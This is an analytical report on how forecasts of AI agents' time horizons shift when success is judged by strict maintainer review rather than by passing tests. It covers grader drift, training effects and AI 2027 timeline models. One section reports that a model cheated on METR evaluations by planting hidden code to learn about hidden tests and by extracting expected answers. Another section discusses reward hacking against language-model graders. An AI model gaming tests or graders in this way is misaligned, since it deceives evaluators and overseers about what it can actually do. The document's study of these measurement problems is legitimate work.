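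Graders also need to score some of the same work, as the judges in the laboratory technicians' exam did. *Reliability of AI Agents* recommends that two people score part of every batch and that at least one person score work from every batch. It treats each new version of a model judge as a new rater. Adjusting for severity assumes that no grader gets systematically harder cases.

*MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models in high-stakes fields, advises teams that revise a rubric to record which dimensions they left unchanged, because only scores on those dimensions can be compared before and after the revision.

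Researchers can't always keep using the same version of a model judge. By May 2026, five older Claude models that Huang and colleagues wanted to use as judges were no longer available from Anthropic. Stored outputs are therefore more useful than stored scores, because when a judge becomes unavailable, researchers can run its replacement on every output since the start of the series. This may change all the levels, but it applies one standard throughout. It is safer to use a judge unrelated to the models under test, or several judges, given how much Sonnet 4.6 seemed to favour its own answers.

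Overlap can't reveal drift that all graders share. If both interview reviewers had become more lenient over the summer, their scores would have risen together and the agent would have appeared to improve. Rescoring some of the March recordings in August would have tested for this. Support tickets gave the company a measure that didn't depend on the reviewers. Between May and September, tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. This drop supports the direction of the trend in the reviewers' scores but can't confirm its size, because the mix of candidates was changing and only some people who have a bad interview complain.

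## Why might strict and lenient criteria improve at different speeds?

Even when graders and rubrics stay the same, success rates under two criteria can grow at different speeds if newer models improve more at what one of them tests. Developers train models largely on work that a program can check, which should help most under lenient criteria. But the best models already pass most tests on shorter tasks, which leaves more room for improvement under strict criteria that also judge the quality of the work. If one general ability drives both, strict and lenient results should improve together.

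### Training on what a program can check

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. This is easiest when a program can calculate the score. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to this kind of training. Such training is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

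Suppose a model writes 16 patches for the same bug and six pass the tests. Three of the six are readable and three are messy, but all six get the same reward. Training will make the model's code more readable only if readable patches pass more often than messy ones, or if some other part of training rewards readability.

If training doesn't change how readable the code is, maintainers will keep accepting the same share of the patches that pass the tests, and a constant share above one half doesn't affect how fast the strict horizon grows. The strict horizon will grow more slowly than the lenient one only if training makes the passing code worse, or if maintainers accept a smaller share of passing patches on long tasks and that share doesn't rise.

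The second possibility could greatly widen the gap between the strict and lenient horizons. Suppose maintainers accept 90% of passing work on one-hour tasks and 10 percentage points less each time the task length quadruples, whichever model did the work. With a length slope of 0.6, the lenient horizon is 1.3 hours when the strict one is 1 hour, 46 hours when the strict one is 16, and 411 hours when the strict one is 64. The strict horizon can never exceed 256 hours, because maintainers accept only half of the passing work at that length.

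There is some evidence that training has affected where progress is fastest. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the measures that show a speed-up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers have targeted and where answers are easy to check. Progress didn't speed up in the same way on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems that models solve without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on this kind of setup. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering), so it could easily have missed a change.

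A program also scores WeirdML, so if the contrast is real, it has more to do with what developers chose to train on than with whether a program could check the answers. The contrast is also between different kinds of task, so it doesn't show that passing tests and satisfying a maintainer have improved at different rates on the same task.

*How to game the METR plot* makes the related argument that METR's trend may not carry over to other work, because METR measures skills that developers are already working on. Many of its tasks in the range that then mattered most for the best models were cybersecurity challenges and machine learning engineering, and OpenAI had said it was targeting those skills in its Codex models. That range had only 14 tasks, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon significantly. The post doesn't accuse developers of trying to improve their position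 on METR's chart.

That is a good reason to doubt that METR's trend holds for all work, but a weaker reason to expect slower growth under a strict criterion. Extra practice in machine learning engineering may improve both the quality of a model's code in that field and the number of tests it passes.

Another explanation is that some requirements are never written down. A maintainer may know that a project avoids a certain library, or that nobody will use a feature in the form the issue requests. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. This is a single observation of one model. To show slower growth, METR would need to know whether earlier models were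 just as bad at such choices.

### When agents satisfy the grader without doing the task

Training that rewards any passing attempt also rewards attempts that pass by cheating. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defined cheating as improving performance by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

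A model can sometimes pass an automated grader by cheating, which is called reward hacking, and a benchmark's designers have to decide how to score those runs. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. It usually counts a run that succeeded by cheating as a failure, so its published time horizons already use a stricter criterion than the automated grader alone.

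For two OpenAI models, there are figures for the horizon under both rules:

| Model | 50% horizon, cheating counts as failure | 50% horizon, cheating counts as success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 13 hours | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | over 270 hours | over 24 |

The figures for GPT-5.4 come from gentic.news, which took them from an observer's account of METR's results. R&D World reports METR's three figures for Sol. In the third, METR discarded the cheating runs, and Sol's horizon was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Discarding those runs removed the data for several long tasks, and long tasks do the most to determine a strong model's horizon. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities.

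Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that a time horizon of 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. With cheating allowed, Sol's horizon would be nearly seven working weeks.

In the table, the horizon doubled once from GPT-5.4 to Sol under the strict rule and more than four times under the lenient one. But two models from one company can't establish a trend, and the lenient estimate of 270 hours is far beyond the 16 hours at which METR considers this suite unreliable. Sol was also unusual in having the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had evaluated with its standard agent setup.

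METR's usual rule counts a cheating run as a failure, even though Sol may have been able to solve the task properly and cheated only because it was easier. Counting the run as a success assumes that Sol could have solved the task, which may also be wrong. If OpenAI's next model has the same skills but cheats less, its horizon under the usual rule could jump.

METR also thinks the prompts in its agent setup can affect how often models cheat. An apparent trend in cheating could therefore partly reflect changes in those prompts.

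Reward hacking is still the most direct way for lenient results to improve faster than strict ones, because a trick raises the score only under the lenient criterion. It may also have happened on the Remote Labor Index, where AI graders calibrated on older models overstated the success of newer ones. In both cases, though, the gap in growth appears when nobody checks carefully for deception. If maintainers carefully reviewed honest work, they might find no such gap.

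### Do judgment tasks improve more slowly?

METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes work whose quality depends on judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

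These are gaps in level, which could result either from slow progress on judgment or from progress as fast as in coding but from a much lower starting point. For the philosophical arguments, the news report gives only a comparison with people and no result from an earlier model.

In evaluation design, METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". This bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR's staff, since no design met that standard. The year's progress therefore shows up only under the looser standard.

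Two verbal grades are not enough to measure how fast this progress was. Coding horizons grew about tenfold in a year at METR's latest reported doubling time, but nobody can convert a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" into a comparable number. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a similar gap in level of performance. Where progress was easy to verify, as in finding security vulnerabilities or making code faster, AI companies' internal agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgment and at anticipating what an adversary would do.

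METR could measure growth by giving the same judgment tasks to several generations of models. It already has some suitable tasks. In September, it tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on a benchmark of conceptual reasoning and on Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report (METR, 2026).

An older analysis did cover several generations. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues scored tasks on 16 features that make real work messier than a benchmark, such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. *The length of horizons* quotes their main result, that agents did worse on messier tasks than their length would predict. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, and messiness accounted for about a quarter of the remaining variation between tasks (R² = 0.251). However, performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and the less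 messy tasks.

That is a difference in level without a clear difference in growth. But one objection in the post is that METR's tasks weren't very messy. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15 out of 16 for messiness, and METR had no comparable tasks. A program could also score nearly all of the tasks, so the analysis shows how agents cope with messy conditions when their work only has to meet the usual standard. The analysis ends in March 2025, before most of the growth in reinforcement learning that might have made the two trends diverge.

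More recently, OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier and more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is growing. According to Naam, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. Naam's estimates of METR's 80% horizon for the same models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one.

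This may be the best available evidence of slower growth on real work, but it has two weaknesses. The long horizons in the comparison are estimates from each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, because METR hadn't measured most of those models. An error in that conversion could look like a widening gap. The tasks also aren't fixed, so employees may give models harder ones as the models improve, which would hold down the success rate even at the same task length.

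Naam answers the objection that some of the jobs may be impossible. If 15% of them can't be done, an agent needs a 94% success rate on the rest to reach 80% overall. With a length slope of 0.6, that makes the 80% horizon five times shorter. But if the impossible share stays at 15%, the horizon is five times shorter at every date and grows at the same rate as it would without them. Impossible jobs could therefore explain part of the 33-fold gap, but they would explain slow growth only if employees were assigning more of them over time.

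### Could quality catch up?

One argument for faster growth under strict criteria is that correctness is close to its maximum while quality still has room to rise. This argument applies to success rates but not to log-odds or time horizons, which have no maximum.

Saturation can distort gains in log-odds when some tests are faulty. Suppose faulty tests reject every solution on 5% of tasks, and a patch must pass the tests under both criteria. If the true lenient success rate rises from 90% to 97%, the measured rate rises from 85.5% to 92%, a gain of 0.7 log-odds instead of 1.3. A rise in the true strict rate from 40% to 71% is also a gain of 1.3, but the measured rate rises from 38% to 67%, a gain of 1.2. The strict rate therefore appears to grow much faster, even though the models improved equally by both criteria. Faulty tests are the first explanation to check when strict growth looks faster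 near the top of a benchmark.

The second argument is that developers have a reason to start training on quality once most of an agent's patches pass their tests, because quality is then the main thing that stops customers from using the patches. METR saw a hint that the bottleneck was moving from passing tests to code quality, as many patches from Claude Opus 4 that would previously have failed the tests had only code quality problems. Developers can also reward qualities such as readability in training by using language models to grade them.

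If developers do this, success under strict criteria should grow slowly at first and then speed up. A study that ended before the change would find only the slow growth. The rise on the Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months shows that fast progress is possible on work that only people can judge reliably. It doesn't show why, because the agents' tools and budgets also improved over that period.

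Training on quality also risks more reward hacking. A language model that grades readability or usefulness can make mistakes, and training will reward outputs that exploit them. Scores from that grader could then rise quickly while human reviewers see less improvement. The evidence for this explanation would be stronger if it came from people who had no part in training the models and didn't know which model had produced the work they reviewed.

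### One ability behind both criteria

The simplest explanation for equal growth is that models tend to improve at most skills together. Someone who understands a program well will usually write code that works and that other people can follow. Training that improves understanding would then raise success under both criteria, even if it rewarded only passing tests.

Several results fit the view that training on checkable work also improves other work. METR says on its page of current estimates that a follow-up study found similar exponential trends in other domains, though the time horizons were very different. A single capability score predicts performance on many benchmarks well. Workers' ratings of AI responses also improved by nearly the same log-odds at each of the three pass marks. If training on checkable work improved only checkable work, progress elsewhere should have been much slower.

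We can't learn much about stricter grading from similar trends across benchmarks in other domains, because those benchmarks mostly have answers that a program can check. The workers' pass marks don't help much either, because they all lie on one scale of overall quality.

General ability and selective training probably both matter, and the resulting difference in speed between the criteria can be small. Suppose general improvement adds 1.5 log-odds of success a year under both criteria, and training on tests adds another 0.3 under only the lenient one. If each doubling of task length lowers success by 0.6 log-odds under both, the horizon doubles every 4 months under the lenient criterion and every 4.8 months under the strict one. A comparison like METR's maintainer study, with five models over 15 months, would have little chance of detecting that difference.

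### Instructions and a chance to revise

Some of the gap between criteria may come from how researchers ran the agents. In METR's maintainer study, agents had one attempt, received no feedback, and were not given the standards the maintainers would use to judge their patches.

Before measuring time horizons, METR adjusts its agents to do well on its tasks, most of which are scored automatically. It tries the agents on a small set of practice tasks, chooses the software that gives them tools, and fixes failures unrelated to ability. A strict grader who marks the same runs is therefore comparing agents that were adjusted for automatic scoring but not for the stricter standard.

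METR staff read every issue used in their 2025 comparison of tests and human review, and were confident that agents could solve them without private knowledge. The projects were well documented, and their developers communicated in public. Even so, an agent may not look for a project's standards even if they are available in old discussions, and adding a sentence to its instructions might be enough to make it look.

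Better instructions can help. On GDPval, prompting GPT-5 to inspect its own files raised its win rate against professionals by five points. But they have limits. METR noticed that even Mythos 5 occasionally misread nuanced instructions on difficult tasks.

Detailed instructions and chances to revise affect how fast scores grow only if they help some models more than others. In SkillForgeBench, detailed instructions for particular kinds of work raised the lenient scores of a strong and a weak model by about the same amount, which suggests that they mainly raise scores without changing the growth rate. Revision could help stronger models more because it requires a model to understand criticism and act on it.

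Suppose maintainers accept 10% of an older model's patches and 35% of a newer one's, a difference of 1.6 log-odds. If each model then fixes half of its rejected patches after one round of review, the rates become 55% and 67.5%, and the difference shrinks to 0.5 log-odds. If the older model fixes only a fifth of its rejected patches while the newer one still fixes half, the older model's rate becomes 28% and the difference is 1.7 log-odds. Allowing revision could therefore make progress under the strict criterion look much slower or slightly faster, depending on how much better newer models are at using feedback.

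Each round of review also takes a maintainer's time. Success after revision is the right measure for predicting how useful agents will be to a team that reviews their work. A forecast of how long agents can work unsupervised should use success on the first attempt, with the standards included in the instructions.

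## How far do forecast dates move when the criterion changes?

If a stricter criterion shortens every model's horizon by the same factor, it delays every milestone by the same length of time. The delay is the number of doublings in that factor multiplied by the doubling time. METR's maintainer study found a roughly sevenfold gap, or 2.8 doublings, between the horizon for passing tests and the horizon for satisfying a maintainer. The delay is therefore about 10 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the latest reported figure, and about 20 months if it doubles every seven months, as METR first estimated.

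Using a constant seven-month doubling time, AI Futures Project's *Beyond the Last Horizon* forecasts day-long horizons in 2028 and week-long ones in 2030. If horizons are seven times shorter by maintainers' standards, a week-long horizon becomes a day-long one, so day-long horizons would arrive in 2030 instead of 2028.

METR argued in March 2025 that even a tenfold error in its horizons would shift arrival dates by only about two years. A tenfold change is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months if horizons double every seven months and 12 months if they double every 3.6 months. The argument assumes that the error is the same for every model, so that horizons grow equally fast under both criteria. Suppose instead that the lenient horizon starts at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes and doubles every seven months, while the strict one starts at a tenth of that and doubles every ten months. The strict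 horizon would then reach a work month (167 hours) about 4.6 years after the lenient one.

### From 16 hours to a work month

The table starts from a lenient horizon of 16 hours, above which METR considers measurements with its older suite unreliable. The strict horizon starts seven times shorter, so it must double about 2.8 times to reach 16 hours, and then keep doubling until it reaches the milestone. The time this takes is the total number of doublings multiplied by the strict horizon's doubling time.

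| Months until the horizon reaches (all illustrative) | Work week (40 hours) | Work month (167 hours) | Work year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, doubling every 3.6 months | 5 | 12 | 25 |
| Strict, same growth | 15 | 22 | 35 |
| Strict, growing half as fast | 30 | 45 | 70 |
| Strict, doubling every 2.4 months | 10 | 15 | at least 25 |

If both horizons grow at the same rate, the delay is 10 months for every milestone. If the strict horizon grows half as fast as the other, the delay is 25 months for a work week, 32 for a work month and 45 for a work year.

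The 2.4-month doubling time comes from workers' ratings of text tasks. The strict horizon can't keep growing at that rate here, because it would reach the lenient horizon after about 20 months, at roughly 780 hours, and it can't exceed the lenient one.

Even with a fixed criterion, the trend is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes METR's 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023. If the strict horizon grew at the same rate, it would take between 22 and 33 months to reach a work month. That 11-month difference is about as large as the delay from the sevenfold gap.

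### What AI 2027 assumed

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over coding and then AI research during 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when the scenario's first major milestone, the superhuman coder, would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply.

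Their simpler model starts from METR's 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 15 minutes, and doubles it every 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of six months on real work, measured by how long the best people would take. He raised the requirement to ten years on METR's suite because real work often lacks the clear feedback that METR's tasks provide, and because METR's human times came from people who weren't top experts and didn't know the projects. Jurkovic required only 1.5 months, partly because the people METR had timed had a horizon of about 90 minutes themselves.

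Lifland's allowance is a factor of 20, or 4.3 doublings, which is larger than the sevenfold gap for maintainers' standards. How much it delays the forecast depends on the shape of the trend. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that growth would be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. The next table is a new calculation that leaves out the rest of their model, such as AI speeding up AI research.

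| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months, constant doubling time | Months, each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 6 months (Lifland, real work) | 12 | 54 | 32 |
| 10 years (Lifland, METR's suite) | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |

Lifland's factor of 20 adds 19 months if the doubling time is constant, but only five if each doubling is quicker than the last. In the second case, the doubling times add up to no more than 45 months, so the model reaches any horizon, however long, within that time. This helps explain how Lifland and Jurkovic could disagree 80-fold about the requirement and still both get a median of 2027.

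Their other model adds a number of months for each difference between a benchmark and real work. One difference is close to a change of success criterion, since the AI goes from working with unit tests to working from only a vague description of what the project should deliver. Lifland's median for this step was 6 months, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 45 months. Jurkovic's median was 3 months, and forecasters from the company FutureSearch had a median of 18.

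Jurkovic compared this estimate with METR's results on messy tasks. For tasks under an hour, the best success rate on messier tasks was about 15 months behind the best rate on less messy ones. For longer tasks, the lag was about 7 months. Treating such a lag as a fixed delay assumes that performance on both kinds of task improves at the same rate. Neither model gives the stricter kind of work a separate growth rate, although an interval that extends to 45 months allows for slow progress.

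Other modelling choices moved the dates as much. In May 2025, Lifland moved the simpler model's median from August 2027 to February 2029. Better treatment of diminishing returns to research accounted for 13 months of the change, more than the sevenfold gap would add at the latest doubling time. The blogger titotal criticised the models at length. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* conceded a few mistakes but rejected most of the criticisms.

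Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and later revised this to about 75%. At 75% of the predicted pace, a milestone two years away arrives eight months late and one four years away arrives 16 months late.

### How the later forecasts changed

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. The model starts from METR's trend but also simulates computing power, research staff and the effect of AI on research. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its creators, found that replacing faster-than-exponential growth with exponential growth delayed the milestone by five years, to 2034. With exponential growth and a doubling time of about four months, the date was 2030.

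Kokotajlo was also unsure whether an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one month or 100 years. These requirements are ten doublings apart, which is nearly three and a half years at four months per doubling.

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and the required horizon from three years to one. He lowered the requirement because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. The median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. If we do a simple extrapolation from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, the shorter doubling time brings the date forward by 16 to 18 months and the lower requirement by 6 to 9, depending on which change comes first.

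By August, the forecasters doubted that any finite time horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift (how many times faster software engineers work with AI). All three methods gave similar dates.

Kokotajlo's simple version of the uplift forecast starts from an uplift of 2, assumes that the gain above 1 doubles every five months, and sets the threshold for the Automated Coder at an uplift of 20. The gain must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months and gives a date of May 2028.

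This method doesn't require choosing a horizon, but it still depends on how researchers measure uplift. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. Starting from 4 shortens the wait to 13 months, and starting from 1.04 lengthens it to 44 months.

In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

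The most important evidence for Lifland and colleagues was an estimate of the pace of AI progress rather than a time horizon. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

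Among several other trends they extrapolated, Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI had automated pointed to late 2027, and employees' own estimates of their productivity gains pointed to mid-2028. In the simulations from their main model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date was February 2027.

These forecasts depend on judgments about how much AI speeds up research, not directly on whether maintainers would accept code that passes METR's tests. Those judgments are also uncertain. METR wouldn't have been surprised if Anthropic's progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast as the historical rate. Work that would take a year at the historical rate would take about nine months at the low end and four at the high end.

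### Was the trend or the criterion wrong?

In January, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By March, Cotra considered that too low and expected more than 100 hours. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably.

Both forecasts concern the same kind of task and use the same criterion, so the revision comes from a change in the expected trend. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours in November 2025. To reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, the horizon would have to double in just under six months each time, and to reach 100 hours, in about three. After those 13 months, the forecasts differ by 2.1 doublings, somewhat less than the sevenfold gap, which equals 2.8 doublings. If both doubling times held for two years, the difference would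 grow to nearly four doublings.

The kind of task also made a large difference. Cotra thought agents already had horizons of over 100 hours on extremely well-specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, when METR's estimate for its own suite was about 12 hours. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify as on METR's suite. Its author had expected a factor of four. On randomly selected internal tasks at AI companies, horizons seemed to be a third to a half as long as on METR's suite.

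The easily verified tasks and the internal ones are therefore 40- to 60-fold apart, equivalent to 19 to 21 months of progress at the latest doubling time. Redwood Research says the gap between METR's suite and internal tasks doesn't seem to be growing rapidly. If so, that gap delays forecasts for internal work by only four to six months, whereas Naam's much larger and growing gap would delay them by years.

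Trend forecasts have also been too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls having seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, or 1.8 doublings shorter.

### What if the curve bends?

All the dates so far assume that horizons keep growing. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that a plateau fits METR's data as well as continued growth does. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and found that growth had already begun to slow in June 2025.

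Ge and colleagues' curve had a much smaller average squared error than METR's exponential (27 against 340), but the comparison favours their curve because they measured errors in the horizon itself, while METR fits the horizon's logarithm. On the ordinary scale, the few longest horizons determine the fit, and a tenfold error in GPT-2's horizon of a few seconds adds almost nothing to the average. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested the curve on the data they had used to fit it.

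Later measurements count against this curve. An S-curve of this kind is halfway to its ceiling when growth begins to slow. GPT-5 came out two months after that point, so a curve that passes close to GPT-5's horizon must level off below about 4.6 hours. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 starts above that ceiling, at 5.3 hours.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that multiplies a base ability by a reasoning ability, each following its own S-curve. Its projection stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens unless there is another breakthrough. METR's November update, with a reported doubling time of 3.6 months, shows no sign of flattening. Epoch AI tested candidate curves on data not used to fit them and found progress speeding up on three of four measures, including METR's horizons.

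The model is still a useful warning that a series of S-curves can look exponential as long as new techniques keep arriving, and that past data can't show whether they will. Ge and colleagues considered continued exponential growth plausible and didn't claim to have a rigorous forecast.

A stricter criterion makes a forecast less certain as well as later, because the trend has to continue for longer. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests that someone who knows nothing else about a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. For a trend that has lasted seven years, this gives a 22% chance of ending within two years. In the work-month example, the same rule gives a 13% chance that the trend ends before the lenient date. The chance that it ends before the strict date is 21% with equal growth and 35% if the strict horizon grows half as fast.

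If growth stopped, whether a milestone was ever reached could depend on the criterion. Assuming the gap stayed sevenfold, a lenient horizon that levelled off at 500 hours would pass the work-month mark, but the strict horizon would level off at 71 hours, short of that mark.

A gradual bend affects near milestones less. The next table again starts at 16 hours, with a doubling time of 3.6 months and a sevenfold gap.

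| Months to the milestone (all illustrative) | Work month, lenient | Work month, strict | Ten work years, lenient | Ten work years, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% quicker | 11 | 17 | 24 | 27 |
| Constant doubling time | 12 | 22 | 37 | 47 |
| Each doubling 10% slower | 14 | 29 | 60 | 89 |

Under the lenient criterion, the shape of the curve changes the forecast date for a time horizon of one work month by three months. Switching to the stricter criterion adds ten months if the doubling time is constant. For a time horizon of ten work years, the shape changes the lenient date by three years, while the stricter criterion still adds ten months. The shape therefore matters more for distant milestones such as full automation of coding. According to METR's note on the limits of time horizons, changing one setting for the curve's shape can move the AI Futures Model's date for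 the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

### Can the graph support dates at all?

Some critics think nobody should infer dates from METR's graph. *How to game the METR plot* objects to basing forecasts on a range with only 14 tasks and questions whether horizons add much to ordinary accuracy scores. It reproduces the exponential trend from each model's overall accuracy alone, by assuming that the slope relating success to task length is the same for every model.

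A METR employee replied that the trend doesn't depend on the logistic curve. The tasks' lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' scores rise at a roughly steady rate, so other curves also produce exponential growth. Another reader estimated success separately at each task length, without assuming a curve for the whole range, and found a similar trend with wider confidence intervals. The small number of tasks is therefore a better reason to doubt one model's horizon than to reject the trend across many models.

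Forecasts can also be checked against later results. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February 2025, the seven-month doubling time would have given about three hours a year later. The 3.5-month doubling time that METR had reported for models since 2024 would have given between 10 and 11 hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval that excludes the first figure but includes the second, although METR had changed its task suite in the meantime. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* had attacked the use of the graph to justify short timelines, but its author added a note in 2026 admitting to having been wrong.

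The objection is stronger for horizons of months or years. METR notes that all its tasks are self-contained, while people usually collaborate on projects that last for months. None of the tasks involve repeated interaction with a person, so a three-year horizon could mean doing a job alone or with regular feedback from a manager.

Cotra suspects that the measure may stop making sense at several weeks of work, because people can usually divide longer projects into smaller parts. In the extreme case, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size. Setting the criterion at 80 hours instead of a work year would move the forecast date earlier by 4.6 doublings, or 17 months at the latest doubling time. Cotra doubts that dividing projects would fully work, since doing it well enough for a six-month project might itself take two months.

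Completing a long project also requires much better than 50% reliability on each part. Suppose a six-month project consists of twelve independent 80-hour parts and the agents get one attempt at each. If they succeed at each part 80% of the time, they complete the whole project only 7% of the time. To complete half of such projects, they need a 94% success rate on each part, unless a reviewer can find the failed parts and have the agents redo them. An automated grader that passes faulty work would leave some of those failures in the finished project.
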